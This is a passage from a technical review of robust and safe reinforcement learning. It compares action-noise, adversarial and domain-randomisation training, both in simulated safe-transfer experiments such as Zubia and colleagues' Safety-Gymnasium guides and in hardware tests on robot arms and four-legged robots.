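Lee and Lee also trained policies under random pushes, a test that the original RARL study lacked. On the double pole, this was the best of the methods compared with the ratio method in most conditions. Under a constant push of 2, the cost was 2.54 with random-push training and 0.62 with the ratio method, so a learned adversary clearly helped. Over the whole grid of changed masses, the average costs were 1.28 with random-push training and 0.89 with the ratio method, a difference that chance could produce over 20 training runs. Random pushes may therefore provide much of the protection against changed masses on this task, although they gave the worst result of all on the single pole.

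The study's best result for action disturbances also came from the double pole. The cost of the PR-MDP policies stayed nearly the same for every combination of masses, though it was never very low. When the upper link was twice as heavy as usual and the lower link half as heavy, their cost was 1.65, against 6.17 for the ratio method. With standard masses, however, their cost was more than ten times the ratio method's.

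### Tolerance of disturbed actions and of changed physics

An agent that copes well with disturbed actions may still cope badly with other changes. Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022), in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, tested this on a cart and pole by separately adding errors to the agent's observations, adding a force to the cart's motor, and tapping the top of the pole. They call the taps "dynamics" disturbances, although the masses and lengths stay the same.

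The main tests compared agents trained with PPO, SAC (an ordinary method that includes an entropy bonus), RARL and RAP. Each kind of disturbance came in five forms: random noise, a lasting step, a brief impulse and two repeating waves. The agents tolerated disturbances to their actions best. PPO's performance stayed almost ideal when a constant force of up to 5 newtons acted on the cart. Taps on the pole destabilised every agent much more easily, as did errors in the observations in most cases. Repeating waves in the observations reduced returns almost to zero, but a brief impulse did little harm even when it was large.

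Action disturbances and taps on the pole differ partly because the pole is much lighter than the cart. The standard pole has a mass of 0.1 kg, so it weighs about 1 newton, and the cart is ten times as heavy. A push of 1 newton therefore has a much larger effect on the pole than on the cart. The agent can also cancel a force on the cart directly with its motor, but it can correct a push on the pole only by moving the cart underneath. Control theorists call the first kind of disturbance matched and the second unmatched. Because of these differences, success with one is weak evidence of success with the other.

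The methods designed for robustness had no consistent advantage. RAP did best with random noise on the actions, but PPO, SAC and RARL all withstood larger impulses on the actions than RAP did. SAC's entropy bonus gave no visible protection. SAC did slightly better than the others under small step disturbances to the actions, but failed quickly as the steps grew.

Glossop and colleagues then trained PPO and RAP with different amounts of random noise and tested them with the same kind of noise. Policies trained without extra noise almost always did best. Training with action noise did not obviously improve performance, and certain high levels reduced it sharply. Observation noise made training fail completely. Training with random taps helped a little when the test taps were strong, but doubling PPO's training time reduced this benefit. The researchers suggest that the agent fails to learn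 the cart-pole's behaviour and the noise at the same time.

Control theory suggests a simpler explanation for the actions. Near the upright position, the cart and pole behave almost like a linear system. For a linear system with one state variable x, the next state is Ax + Bu + w, where u is the command and w is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². If future cost is p times the square of the next state, its expected value is

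p(Ax + Bu)² + pσ².

The noise adds pσ², which the agent can't change, so the best command is the same with or without it. As long as the pole stays near upright, an agent can't learn anything useful from such noise. The noise Zubia and colleagues used also weakens each command. This changes what the agent should do, so the weakening may matter more than the randomness.

Further experiments in the same study tested changed physics more directly. In these, RAP's adversaries disturbed the agent's actions, while RARL's adversary pushed the pole or, in a second task, a simulated drone. On the drone, each method beat PPO against its own type of disturbance. But when Glossop and colleagues changed the pole's length and mass, PPO, RARL and RAP showed similar patterns of error. There was little sign that training against disturbed actions helped agents handle the changed pole.

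Domain randomisation gave much larger gains on the cart-pole. When the physical parameters were 1.5 times their standard values, PPO's average error was 17.3, and randomising over the widest range reduced it to 0.18. The same training reduced the error under taps from 20.6 to 1.5, although the agent had not trained with taps. However, it somewhat increased the error in the standard simulator, from 0.18 to 0.28. On the drone, domain randomisation had no obvious advantage, and the error during training did not fall as low as with ordinary PPO.

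Every method performed worse with a lighter drone than with a heavier one, with or without noise on its actions. In theory, action disturbances also offer the least protection when the drone is lighter.

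## Simulation tests of safety after transfer

Zubia and colleagues measured cost instead of reward to test whether action disturbances make an agent safer. They trained guides with different kinds and strengths of disturbance, changed the simulated robot's mass and friction, and recorded each guide's cost when it controlled the robot alone. They then let untrained students control the robot, with the guides taking over after an unsafe event.

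### One robot, three arenas and 64 kinds of physics

The experiments use Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. A small robot called the point drives forwards and backwards and steers. It detects obstacles with 16 simulated laser beams, which can pass through objects, and senses its own speed, acceleration, rotation and heading. Hazards (fixed obstacles), vases (which can move) and the walls around the arena all carry a cost.

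| Task | Obstacles | Cost budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One hazard in the centre | 5 |
| 2 | Five hazards, in new places every epoch | 8 |
| 3 | Eight hazards and eight vases, in new places every epoch | 25 |

An epoch is 2,000 steps of training. The target environments add a goal for the student to reach and change the robot's physics. Zubia and colleagues tested eight masses and eight friction values, evenly spaced from 0.5 to 1.5 times their nominal values, which gives 64 combinations. None of these uses the nominal mass or friction, because the multipliers closest to 1 are 0.93 and 1.07.

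A heavy robot on a slippery floor should be the hardest to control. The word "damping" in one of the 2025 paper's captions suggests that friction is a drag proportional to speed. In that case, a robot with half the nominal friction would have twice the top speed. If it also had 1.5 times the mass, it would coast six times as far as the nominal robot after cutting the throttle at top speed. A robot with half the mass and 1.5 times the friction would coast 22% as far as the nominal robot.

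The disturbances in these experiments can't fully imitate the heavy robot on the slippery floor. At the nominal top speed, that robot braking at full power slows only as fast as the simulated robot does with its motor off. To imitate this, an adversary would have to turn full braking into no braking, which requires an α of at least 0.5, but the largest α in the experiments was 0.35. A guide that keeps the heavy robot safe on that floor must therefore have learned a more general caution, such as keeping its distance from hazards.

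### Worst case, tail and jump-start

For each guide, Zubia and colleagues estimated the expected cost under each of the 64 combinations. The worst case is the highest of these costs, and the average is the mean of all 64. The 0.1-tail is the mean over the worst tenth, or about six combinations, so it depends less on a single outlier than the worst case does.

They judge students by the safety jump-start, which compares the cost of the first epoch with a guide to the cost of learning from scratch:

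jump-start = E[(c_guided − c_scratch) / c_scratch].

If either cost is below the budget d, the formula uses d instead. A negative jump-start means the guide reduced the cost. Suppose the budget is 8 and a student learning from scratch has a cost of 400. A guided student with no cost still counts as 8, so its jump-start is (8 − 400)/400, or −98%. If the student learning from scratch has a cost of only 40, the best possible jump-start is −80%. No student can reach −100%, which Zubia and colleagues describe as a fully safe transfer.

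The jump-start has no upper limit, which makes averages hard to interpret. Suppose a student learning from scratch incurs a cost of 10 or 190 with equal probability, while a guided student always incurs a cost of 60. The guide reduces the expected cost from 100 to 60, but the two jump-starts are +500% and −68%, which average +216%. The physics that gives the worst jump-start can also be fairly harmless in absolute terms, if an unguided student does little damage there.

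Zubia and colleagues define three further measures: how much sooner the guided student becomes permanently safe, how much more reward it earns at the start, and how much sooner it reaches its best return. They say they aim to minimise the worst-case jump-start while keeping the last of these measures above a threshold. But their tables for students cover only the safety jump-start, because measuring it takes one epoch of training instead of a full run.

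### The cost of the guides driving alone

Under nominal physics, most guides learned a safe policy and earned a movement bonus just below 20. Noise and adversaries did not visibly reduce that bonus. The next table shows the results in the same arenas, still without a goal, after the mass and friction changed.

| Training | α | Task 1: worst | Average | Task 2: worst | Average | Task 3: worst | Average |
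|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 0 | 805.1 | 316.7 | 862.6 | 268.6 | 536.9 | 89.3 |
| Random noise | 0.06 | 843.2 | 221.5 | 353.3 | 41.2 | 635.0 | 130.6 |
| Random noise | 0.12 | 873.5 | 438.1 | 842.8 | 179.2 | 89.7 | 34.2 |
| Random noise | 0.17 | 780.8 | 150.5 | 692.8 | 110.4 | 725.0 | 95.8 |
| Random noise | 0.23 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 91.3 | 21.5 | 286.2 | 126.5 |
| Random noise | 0.29 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 95.7 | 18.1 | 859.0 | 168.2 |
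| Random noise | 0.35 | 134.5 | 11.5 | 271.6 | 58.6 | 833.6 | 190.1 |
| Adversary | 0.06 | 880.4 | 537.2 | 769.5 | 108.6 | 219.7 | 49.0 |
| Adversary | 0.12 | 840.0 | 302.7 | 626.6 | 75.8 | 338.1 | 45.3 |
| Adversary | 0.17 | 484.0 | 87.7 | 713.9 | 109.7 | 166.4 | 65.5 |
| Adversary | 0.23 | 790.7 | 372.5 | 773.0 | 97.5 | 459.9 | 102.8 |
| Adversary | 0.29 | 38.5 | 2.7 | 233.8 | 52.6 | 699.5 | 143.7 |
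| Adversary | 0.35 | 742.5 | 294.2 | 211.4 | 57.2 | 255.3 | 84.7 |
| Entropy bonus | 0 | 147.4 | 9.7 | 668.7 | 108.2 | 892.7 | 262.4 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.001 | 594.2 | 13.2 | 551.1 | 59.3 | 877.6 | 186.4 |

The best results are in task 1, where random noise cut the worst case from 805.1 to 2.3 at α = 0.23 and to 3.2 at α = 0.29. These are the only two of the 45 guides whose worst case is within the budget. In task 2, the lowest worst case was 91.3, about a tenth of the undisturbed guide's 862.6 but 11 times the budget. In task 3, random noise at α = 0.12 reduced the worst case from 536.9 to 89.7, against a budget of 25, but noise at α = 0.29 raised it to 859.0.

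In the two harder tasks, no guide stayed within its budget even on average over the 64 combinations. The lowest average was 18.1 in task 2 and 34.2 in task 3. The disturbances often made guides much safer, but most were still unsafe.

Many of the failures were severe. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, as is usual in Safety-Gymnasium, a cost of 800 means the robot violated a constraint for most of it. The robot may have stopped inside a hazard or driven out of bounds and stayed there.

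These comparisons assume that the costs and the budgets are on the same scale, which neither version of the paper confirms. The theory defines cost as a discounted sum, but neither version gives the discount factor γ or the length of an episode. If γ is 0.99 and the cost per step is at most 1, the sum can't exceed 100, yet the table contains values near 900. Either the reported costs are undiscounted or γ is at least 0.9988.

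If the budgets are discounted at γ = 0.99 and the costs are undiscounted sums over 1,000 steps, the budgets of 5, 8 and 25 correspond to about 50, 80 and 250 in the table for a robot that incurs cost at a steady rate. Six guides would then have a worst case within budget instead of two, with still none in task 2. Many more guides would be within budget on average. However, the definition of the jump-start compares cost and budget directly, which suggests that Zubia and colleagues treat them as being on the same scale.

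### Whether stronger disturbances help

The table contains only one guide for each setting, so Zubia and colleagues warn that the differences aren't statistically significant and can't show how α affects cost. They still claim that some guides are more robust than others, because they measured each guide's expected cost accurately. Both points are reasonable, since repeated test episodes can establish that one guide is safer than another, but not that a second guide trained in the same way would be equally safe.

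The jumps between neighbouring values of α look like chance variation in training. In task 1, the worst case for adversarial training went from 484.0 to 790.7, then down to 38.5 and back up to 742.5, as α rose from 0.17 to 0.35. A gradual change in α is unlikely to have such an erratic effect.

Pooling the guides gives a little more evidence. The next table shows the average worst-case cost of the six guides trained with weaker disturbances (three with noise and three with an adversary) and of those trained with stronger ones.

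| Disturbance strength | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one guide) | 805 | 863 | 537 |
| 0.06 to 0.17 (six guides) | 784 | 666 | 362 |
| 0.23 to 0.35 (six guides) | 285 | 279 | 566 |

Stronger disturbances were associated with much lower costs in tasks 1 and 2. If disturbance strength made no difference, a ranking this favourable to the stronger group would occur by chance in about 0.8% of cases in task 1 and 2% in task 2. The trend reverses in task 3, where a ranking this favourable to the weaker group would occur by chance in about 9% of cases. These percentages are only rough because they are calculated as if the guides were independent and combine two kinds of disturbance.

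The first two tasks, but not the third, give some support to the hypothesis that a larger α makes a guide safe under a wider range of physics. A crowded arena may be part of the reason. With 16 obstacles, a strongly disturbed robot has few routes it can follow without touching something, so training may have less safe behavior to reward. Training several new guides at each setting would show whether the reversal is real.

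The evidence that disturbed guides generally have lower worst-case costs is also weaker than it looks from a count of successes. Of the 36 guides trained with noise or an adversary, 27 had a lower worst-case cost than the undisturbed guide for the same task. But the 12 comparisons in each task all use the same undisturbed guide, so one bad training run could make many disturbed guides look good. Among the 13 guides in each task, the undisturbed one had the fifth highest worst-case cost in task 1, the highest in task 2 and the sixth highest in task 3. If disturbances had no effect, the undisturbed guides would rank at least this badly overall about 10% of the time.

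### Random noise, adversaries and entropy

Neither random noise nor the adversary was consistently better. Averaged over the six strengths, the worst-case cost was lower with noise in task 1 (440 against 629) and task 2 (391 against 555), but lower with the adversary in task 3 (356 against 571). In task 3, five of the six adversary guides beat the undisturbed guide, compared with only two of the six noise guides.

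In theory, a cost-maximising adversary prepares an agent for worse conditions than random noise at the same α. But neither version gives the mean or spread of the noise, so equal values of α may not mean equally strong disturbances here. Some of the adversaries may also have learned only weak attacks.

The entropy results are too few for a firm comparison. Zubia and colleagues tried nine positive entropy weights under nominal physics, but they tabulate results under changed physics for only one, 0.001. Compared with a weight of zero, this weight lowered the worst case in task 2 from 668.7 to 551.1 and hardly changed it in task 3. In task 1 the worst case rose from 147.4 to 594.2, largely because of a single combination of mass and friction, while the average over all 64 combinations rose only from 9.7 to 13.2.

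The worst cases in the two rows with α = 0 are 805.1 and 147.4 in task 1, and 536.9 and 892.7 in task 3. The rows should match if the guides differ only in their disturbances, and neither version explains why they don't. The most likely reason is that the guides used different learning algorithms. The formulas for noise and the adversary treat the policy's output as a single action, which fits DDPG, while the entropy formula requires a policy that assigns probabilities to actions, which fits SAC. Zubia and colleagues use these two algorithms for their students.

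If so, the entropy guides can't be compared directly with the others, because the algorithm changed along with the disturbance. In task 1, the change of algorithm would have reduced the worst case more than any of the three weaker noise strengths did. If instead both rows come from the same algorithm and differ by chance, then chance alone can change a guide's worst case by more than 650, as much as most of the improvements in the table.

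### Untrained students with a guide

The students began learning in the target environments, which had a goal and different physics. Zubia and colleagues trained deterministic students with DDPG and stochastic students with SAC. Every guide worked with both kinds of student.

The student tables for noise and adversarial training don't include an undisturbed guide, so they can't show whether the disturbances improved the jump-start. Student results for undisturbed guides are available only from the entropy experiments. The next table compares these with the mean results for the 12 guides trained with noise or an adversary.

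| Task and student | 12 disturbed guides: average jump-start | Worst case | Undisturbed guide: average jump-start | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, deterministic | −86% | −59% | −91% | −69% |
| 2, deterministic | −84% | −32% | −86% | −34% |
| 3, deterministic | −80% | −39% | −72% | +12% |
| 1, stochastic | −18% | +164% | −46% | +45% |
| 2, stochastic | −52% | +115% | −57% | +80% |
| 3, stochastic | −52% | +61% | −40% | +132% |

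Having a guide usually helped. Averaged over the 64 combinations, the jump-start was negative for every deterministic student and for 39 of the 42 pairings of a guide with a stochastic student. The undisturbed guide did better than the typical disturbed guide in task 1 and slightly better in task 2, but in task 3 it did worse than every disturbed guide for both kinds of student.

This pattern matches how well the undisturbed guides drove alone. The task 1 guide had a low average cost of 9.7, while the task 3 guide had the highest average cost of any guide in that task, 262.4. The students' results may therefore reflect the quality of these two guides more than any effect of the disturbances.

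For every guide, at least one combination of mass and friction gave guided stochastic students a higher relative cost than those learning alone. All 42 worst-case results for stochastic students were positive, ranging from +18.8% to +263.5%. Deterministic students had a positive worst case with only two guides.

Measurement error accounts for some of this, because taking the worst of 64 noisy measurements exaggerates the true worst case. If every combination had the same true jump-start and each measurement had a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, the worst measurement would be about 117 points too high on average. The 0.1-tail, which Zubia and colleagues introduced to reduce the effect of outliers, is also positive for stochastic students with all 42 guides, though by as little as 1.3%, so the problem is not confined to one odd combination per guide.

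A guide can also be safe alone but bad at rescuing a student. In task 1, the guide trained with random noise at α = 0.29 had a worst case of only 3.2 when driving alone, but the stochastic students it helped had a worst-case jump-start of +195%. Zubia and colleagues present this guide as an extreme example of robustness that doesn't transfer.

A plausible explanation is that this guide was bad at leaving the hazard because it had seldom entered it when driving alone. If the guide stopped or circled there after taking over, the cost would grow at every step, whereas a stochastic student on its own might wander out. For example, if learning from scratch had a total cost of 200 and the guide got stuck long enough to raise the total to 590, the jump-start would be +195%.

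The better figures for deterministic students don't necessarily mean they were safer. Their tendency to get stuck also raises the cost of learning from scratch, so almost any guide looks helpful by comparison. The tables give only relative costs, so they don't show which kind of student did less damage.

### The transfer with a jump-start near −100%

Zubia and colleagues also followed students in task 2 for 500 epochs, about a million steps, with 1.5 times the mass and half the friction. This combination had the highest cost for the average guide. They compared a student whose guide had trained with random noise at α = 0.29, one with a non-robust guide, and one learning from scratch.

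The student with the robust guide had a jump-start close to −100%, so training was safe from the first epoch. It also earned far more reward at the start than the student with the non-robust guide. This is the strongest evidence that the whole method can work, because the test combined an unfamiliar task, difficult physics and an untrained student.

The same guide looks less reliable over the full range of physics:

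| Measure for the task 2 guide with noise at α = 0.29 | Worst case | 0.1-tail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost when driving alone (budget 8) | 95.7 | 59.7 | 18.1 |
| Jump-start, deterministic student | −55.8% | −59.5% | −87.3% |
| Jump-start, stochastic student | +86.2% | +26.8% | −63.7% |

The long training run therefore didn't use the worst physics for this guide, although it used the worst physics for guides on average. Under some other mass and friction, a stochastic student helped by this guide had a jump-start of +86.2%. Zubia and colleagues don't state whether the student in the long run was deterministic or stochastic.

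The chosen guide was also a favourable one, with the lowest average cost and the lowest 0.1-tail of all the guides in task 2. Its success shows what a good guide can achieve, but a designer who trained one new guide at α = 0.29 might get a much worse one, and could not test it in the target environment beforehand.

Zubia and colleagues describe the non-robust guide differently in the two versions. In the 2024 version, they say it was the guide trained without action noise. In the 2025 version, they say they trained it with the method of Yang and colleagues, which uses SAC with a cost constraint. If the second description is right and the noise guides used DDPG, the comparison changes both the learning algorithm and the disturbance, so it can't show that noise alone gave the robust guide its advantage.

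### Replication and related tests

Zubia and colleagues published their code, so other researchers can train more guides at each setting. A useful replication would include a guide trained without disturbances for every learning algorithm, and would report the students' absolute costs and the spread between training runs. *Adversarial attacks for safe transfer in reinforcement learning*, an undated project page from Eindhoven University of Technology, describes a student project on the same problem, supervised by Simão. The plan is to train safe agents under adversarial attack and test them after transfer, but the page gives no results.

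Other studies have tested constrained agents against disturbances without this kind of transfer. Li, Hu and colleagues (*Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances*, 2023) trained a controller to stay safe while an adversary applied external disturbances to make it fail. Their method learns a set of states from which the controller can stay safe whatever the adversary does, and uses that set to restrict the policy while it maximises reward. On classic control tasks, the controller never violated the constraints under the worst disturbances the adversary learned, while the other methods violated them many times.

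That result is stronger than a low average cost because it required zero violations. But Li and colleagues disturbed the system from outside, not through the agent's actions, and their main test used the same kind of attack as the training. Their result supports training against an adversary that targets safety instead of reward, but it doesn't show that disturbing an agent's actions would keep it safe with a different mass or less friction.

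*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) provides some further support for the entropy bonus. In its experiments, entropy regularisation led constrained agents to prefer states with many safe actions still available, where they could more easily survive a wrong action. The trained policies also kept to their constraints better when noise changed their actions. However, action noise is a milder test than a permanently heavier robot, and Zubia and colleagues found no consistent gain from the one positive entropy weight they tested under changed physics.

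Changes in mass and friction are only part of what can go wrong after a transfer. *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023) argues that adversarial methods prepare an agent for one type of disturbance, such as a push or a changed action, while real disturbances take many forms that designers can't easily model. The 64 combinations include no sideways slip, motor delay or sensor error, so even the two guides that stayed within budget throughout task 1 might fail if these occur.

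## Tests on physical robots

In a simulated transfer test, researchers choose how the target environment differs from the source. Zubia and colleagues changed only mass and friction. On a physical robot, friction, motor delay, sensor error and the flexibility of parts can all differ from the simulation at once, by amounts nobody knows exactly. In the hardware studies closest to action disturbances, researchers add random torques at a robot's joints. In others, they learn a correction to the actions from real data, or train a safety controller against an adversary that pushes the robot.

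### A robot arm trained with random forces

In *Crossing the Gap*, Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020) trained policies in simulation and ran them without further learning on a real Sawyer, a robot arm with seven joints. In the reaching task, the arm had to move its hand to a point above a table. In the pushing task, it had to push a small block, the puck, to a goal. In the sliding task, it had to tilt a cardboard plate so that the puck slid to a goal without falling off.

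Random force injection keeps the simulator's physical parameters fixed and adds a zero-mean random force to each joint at every time step. The number of forces to tune ranges from 7 to 13 depending on the task, so the method apparently also applies forces to the puck, which has six degrees of freedom. The main comparison was with domain randomisation, which varied 56 parameters for reaching and 67 for pushing. These included some action noise, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of action disturbances.

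The real arm attempted each goal seven times, with three goals for reaching, three for pushing and one for sliding. The table shows counts for policies without memory, calculated from the reported rates.

| Training | Reaching: successes out of 21 | Pushing: successes out of 21 | Sliding: successes out of 7 | Sliding: puck fell, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed simulator | 4 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
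| Domain randomisation | 13 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Random forces | 18 | 17 | 1 | 4 |
| Random forces, sensor noise and delay | 15 | 8 | 0 | 1 |

Training with random forces clearly worked better than training in a fixed simulator, but its advantage over domain randomisation is less certain. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 16% of cases on reaching and 0.4% on pushing. These figures assume independent attempts, but seven attempts by one policy at the same goal tend to succeed or fail together. The domain-randomised policy also succeeded in only 55% of simulated pushing tests that varied the physics as in training, so it may not have learned the task well. Valassakis and colleagues conclude only that random forces did no worse than the other methods and were much easier to set up. Tuning them took a few hours, compared with several days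 for domain randomisation.

The sliding task is the only one with something like a safety cost, dropping the puck, and on the real arm the policy trained with random forces did worse on this measure than the domain-randomised policy. The random-force policy never dropped the puck in simulation but dropped it in four of seven attempts on the real arm. The domain-randomised policy never dropped it on the real arm, but it never reached the goal either. A designer who looked only at success rates would therefore have picked the policy that dropped the puck more often. With so few attempts, chance would produce a difference in drops this large about 7% of the time.

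Policies with a memory of past observations mostly did worse. With random forces, the memory-based policy reached its goal in 2 of 21 attempts and dropped the puck every time. Valassakis and colleagues suggest that the episodes may have been too short for such a policy to infer the physics.

### When a torque is an action disturbance

A torque added at a joint is an action disturbance if the policy could have commanded the same change. On many walking robots, the policy outputs a target angle q* for each joint, and a motor controller then computes the torque

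τ = K_p(q* − q) − K_d q̇,

where q is the joint's current angle, q̇ is its speed, and K_p and K_d are fixed gains. Adding a random torque τ_r has the same effect as replacing the target q* with q* + τ_r/K_p. With K_p = 80, a torque of 20 newton metres shifts the target by 0.25 radians, or about 14 degrees. The match is not quite perfect, because the motor controller runs faster than the policy and the random torque can change several times during one action.

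Unlike the blends that Zubia and colleagues use, this disturbance leaves the agent's command at full strength.

A push on the robot's body is an external force (unmatched uncertainty) rather than an action disturbance. A four-legged robot with 12 motors has 18 equations of motion, one for each joint and six for the position and rotation of the body. Motor torques appear only in the joint equations, while a push on the body appears in the other six. *Learning Torque Control for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2022) includes such pushes in training. Every 15 seconds, the simulator resets the body's horizontal velocity to a random value of up to 1 metre per second in each direction.

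The Sawyer arm falls in between. It has a motor at every joint, but in the reaching task the policy commands only the hand's velocity. A random torque could move the elbow or twist the hand in ways the policy cannot.

### Random torques on four-legged robots

Campanaro, Gangapurwala and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Deploying Robust Locomotion Policies with Minimal Dynamics Randomization*, adapted random force injection to two four-legged robots, the ANYmal C and the Unitree A1. At first they applied forces to the body as well as the joints. With forces above 5 newtons or torques above 3 newton metres, the simulated ANYmal learned to hop on all four legs at once. This gait resisted pushes, but it wasted energy and was unsuitable for the real robot, so they disturbed only the joints.

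They compared four versions of the disturbance:

- a new random torque at every step of the motor controller;
- a random torque that stays constant for a whole episode;
- both added together;
- new torques in half of the simulated environments and constant torques in the other half.

Campanaro and colleagues compared the policies in a second simulator, running 50 trials for each condition. The ANYmal had eight seconds to advance 2.5 metres, which meant climbing at least one step of a random staircase. Its body mass ranged from 22 to 65 kg, instead of the 27 kg used in training. Policies trained with new torques at every step were the least robust. Those trained with constant torques or the half-and-half version had success rates about 53% higher on average across the changed masses. They often came close to, and sometimes outperformed, a policy trained with domain randomisation and a learned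 model of the motors.

The difference between changing and constant torques fits the earlier result for linear systems, where noise with mean zero worsens performance by an amount that the agent can't reduce. A constant torque acts like a load that the robot carries throughout the episode. The agent does better if it compensates for this load, which it can do here because its observations include past errors in the joint angles. Real changes such as extra weight also last for a whole episode. Zubia and colleagues used noise that varies from step to step, so it would be worth testing whether noise that persists for an episode produces safer guides.

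In the half-and-half version, torques of up to 40 newton metres also made the robot more tolerant of extra mass than torques of up to 20. This agrees with the hypothesis that a larger disturbance covers a wider range of physics, although the experiment measured successful climbing, not safety cost.

On hardware, Campanaro and colleagues tested only policies trained with the half-and-half method. The ANYmal walked over uneven ground indoors and outdoors, and carried a robot arm that was not in its training simulation. The A1 walked on wet ground, recovered from slips and withstood kicks. They report neither the number of attempts or falls nor a comparison with another method on the real robots. These runs show that transfer is possible after training with random torques, but not how reliable it is or how much the torques contributed.

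When a project combines several robustness measures, it is even harder to tell what each one contributes. The training in *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* (2024) varies friction, damping, mass and the centre of mass, changes the gains of each joint's motor controller by up to 30%, and adds pushes and rough terrain for some skills. A changed gain alters the torque that a command produces, so it works much like an action disturbance. Xie, Da and colleagues note in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* that studies of legged robots have reached conflicting conclusions about which factors matter and what role varying the dynamics plays.

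### How much of the gap an action change can express

Engineers can record how a real robot moves, then look for a change to its actions that would make the simulated robot move the same way. *ASAP* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) did this with the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot that copies human movements such as kicks and jumps.

1. They train a policy in simulation, run it on the robot, and record the robot's states s and actions a.
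2. They train a second policy, π^Δ, to output a correction to each action. It earns more reward when the simulator's next state under a + π^Δ(s, a) is closer to the recorded one, and it pays a penalty for large corrections.
3. They fix the correction, build it into the simulator and continue training the original policy there.
4. They run the new policy on the robot without the correction.

For example, if the real leg motors are weaker than the simulated ones, the correction learns to reduce the leg commands, so the original policy has to control weaker legs. Like an action disturbance, the correction changes the action, but it is meant to imitate the real robot rather than to cause harm.

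Gao and colleagues first used two other simulators, IsaacSim and Genesis, in place of the real robot. They replayed recorded actions in the training simulator and measured how far the body parts deviated from their recorded positions. The table gives this error in millimetres for one-second replays.

| Correction | IsaacSim | Genesis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8 | 82.5 |
| Best-fitting physical parameters | 77.6 | 76.5 |
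| Learned change to the next state | 68.1 | 50.2 |
| Learned change to the action | 37.9 | 36.9 |

Changing the actions removed a little over half of the error. The rest could come from differences that no joint command can reproduce, or from imperfect training. A shortage of data is a less likely cause, because increasing the data from 4,300 to 43,000 samples lowered the fine-tuned policies' error by only 0.65%. Changing the next state instead did worse on this measure, although in principle it can express everything that changing the action can, and more. Gao and colleagues attribute the worse result to overfitting. Changing the next state was slightly better at matching the robot's pose relative to its own body.

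On the real G1, correcting all 23 joints would have required more than 400 recorded clips. Fast movements overheated the motors, and two robots broke during data collection. Gao and colleagues therefore corrected only the four ankle joints, using 100 clips. The position error fell from 61.2 to 50.2 mm (18%) on a kick from the recorded movements, and from 159 to 112 mm (30%) on a movement that was not recorded. Because the correction covered only the ankles, the results don't show how much of the full gap between simulator and robot an action change could represent.

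On the real robot, Gao and colleagues compared the fine-tuned policy with the policy before fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't test the learned correction against random disturbances. They conclude from a separate analysis that fine-tuning with the correction works better than fine-tuning with random action noise, which is plausible because the correction uses data from the target environment. But collecting those data requires running a policy that isn't yet adapted to that environment, and safe transfer is supposed to prevent damage like the two broken robots. Random and adversarial disturbances don't require such data.

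A learned correction could also help a designer choose α. In an NR-MDP with actions between −1 and 1, the adversary can shift a command near zero by at most α. If similar robots have needed corrections of up to 0.2 on that scale, α should be at least 0.2.

### Safety controllers trained against an adversary

An adversary can also help train a separate controller whose only task is to keep the robot safe. In *ISAACS*, Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022) trained such a controller for a small simulated race car while an adversary tried to make it leave the road, hit an obstacle or turn more than 90 degrees from the direction of the road. The adversary could apply five disturbances at each moment. Two were action disturbances, added to the acceleration and steering commands, and the other three moved or turned the car directly.

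The car was simple enough for Hsu and colleagues to compute the best safety controller numerically. The learned controller failed from 10.4% of the states in which the computed one stayed safe. For 12% of the states where the learned controller failed against the true worst case, a simulation with the learned adversary wrongly predicted safety. A designer who tests a guide only against the adversary from its own training could make the same mistake. Still, the learned controller tolerated strong disturbances far better than one trained with random disturbances.

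Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Gameplay Filters*, applied this approach to two real four-legged robots, the Ghost Robotics Spirit S40 and the Unitree Go2. In simulation, the adversary pushed the robot's torso with an external force of up to 50 newtons rather than disturbing its actions. The robot failed if any part of it other than its feet touched the ground.

On the real robot, a walking policy proposes each action. The program first simulates that action followed by the safety controller, with the trained adversary attacking throughout. If the simulated robot reaches a stable stance without failing, the real robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the safety controller takes over. This filter is meant to intervene before a failure, whereas the guide of Zubia and colleagues takes over only after the first cost.

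The researchers then pulled on the walking robots and sent the S40 over irregular terrain, which was not part of its training. The table shows how many of ten runs ended without a failure. The simpler filter in the third column uses a learned estimate of safety instead of a simulation.

| Test | Filter with simulation | Filter with learned estimate | Walking policy alone | Manufacturer's controller |
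|---|---|---|---|---|
| S40, pulls | 7 | 4 | 0 | – |
| S40, irregular terrain | 10 | 5 | 5 | – |
| Go2, pulls | 8 | – | 0 | 7 |

The terrain result is the most encouraging, because training against pushes helped with a different kind of change. If the two filters were equally good on the terrain, a gap this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time, compared with 37% for the S40 pulls. However, the filter slowed the robot. Successful runs over the terrain averaged 41 seconds, compared with 16 for the walking policy alone. On the Go2, the filter did only slightly better than the manufacturer's controller, though the filter faced stronger pulls. Nguyen and colleagues warn against comparing small differences because nobody can repeat a pull exactly.

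The researchers also measured the largest pull that the S40 withstood under different policies, a rare hardware comparison between a learned adversary and random disturbances. The robot withstood 100 to 150 newtons, depending on the direction, with the policy trained against the adversary, and 43 to 72 newtons with the one trained with random disturbances. It withstood 140 to 174 newtons when it held a fixed stance. The complete safety controller combines the adversary-trained policy with that stance, but its recorded values, 59 to 99 newtons, were lower than those for either alone. Some of the recorded forces are only lower bounds, because the researchers could not pull harder when the robot moved with the pull.

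The training objective mattered at least as much as the adversary. A policy trained only to avoid failure against an adversary overreacted and flipped over before anyone pulled it. Policies also trained to reach a stable stance did much better. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) also requires the robot to stay safe after reaching its target. In its tests, a Go2 robot had to jump a 25 cm gap, and the simulated tests included adversarial pushes of up to 30 newtons. A controller trained only to reach the far side safely often got across but was liable to fail while landing or regaining its balance.

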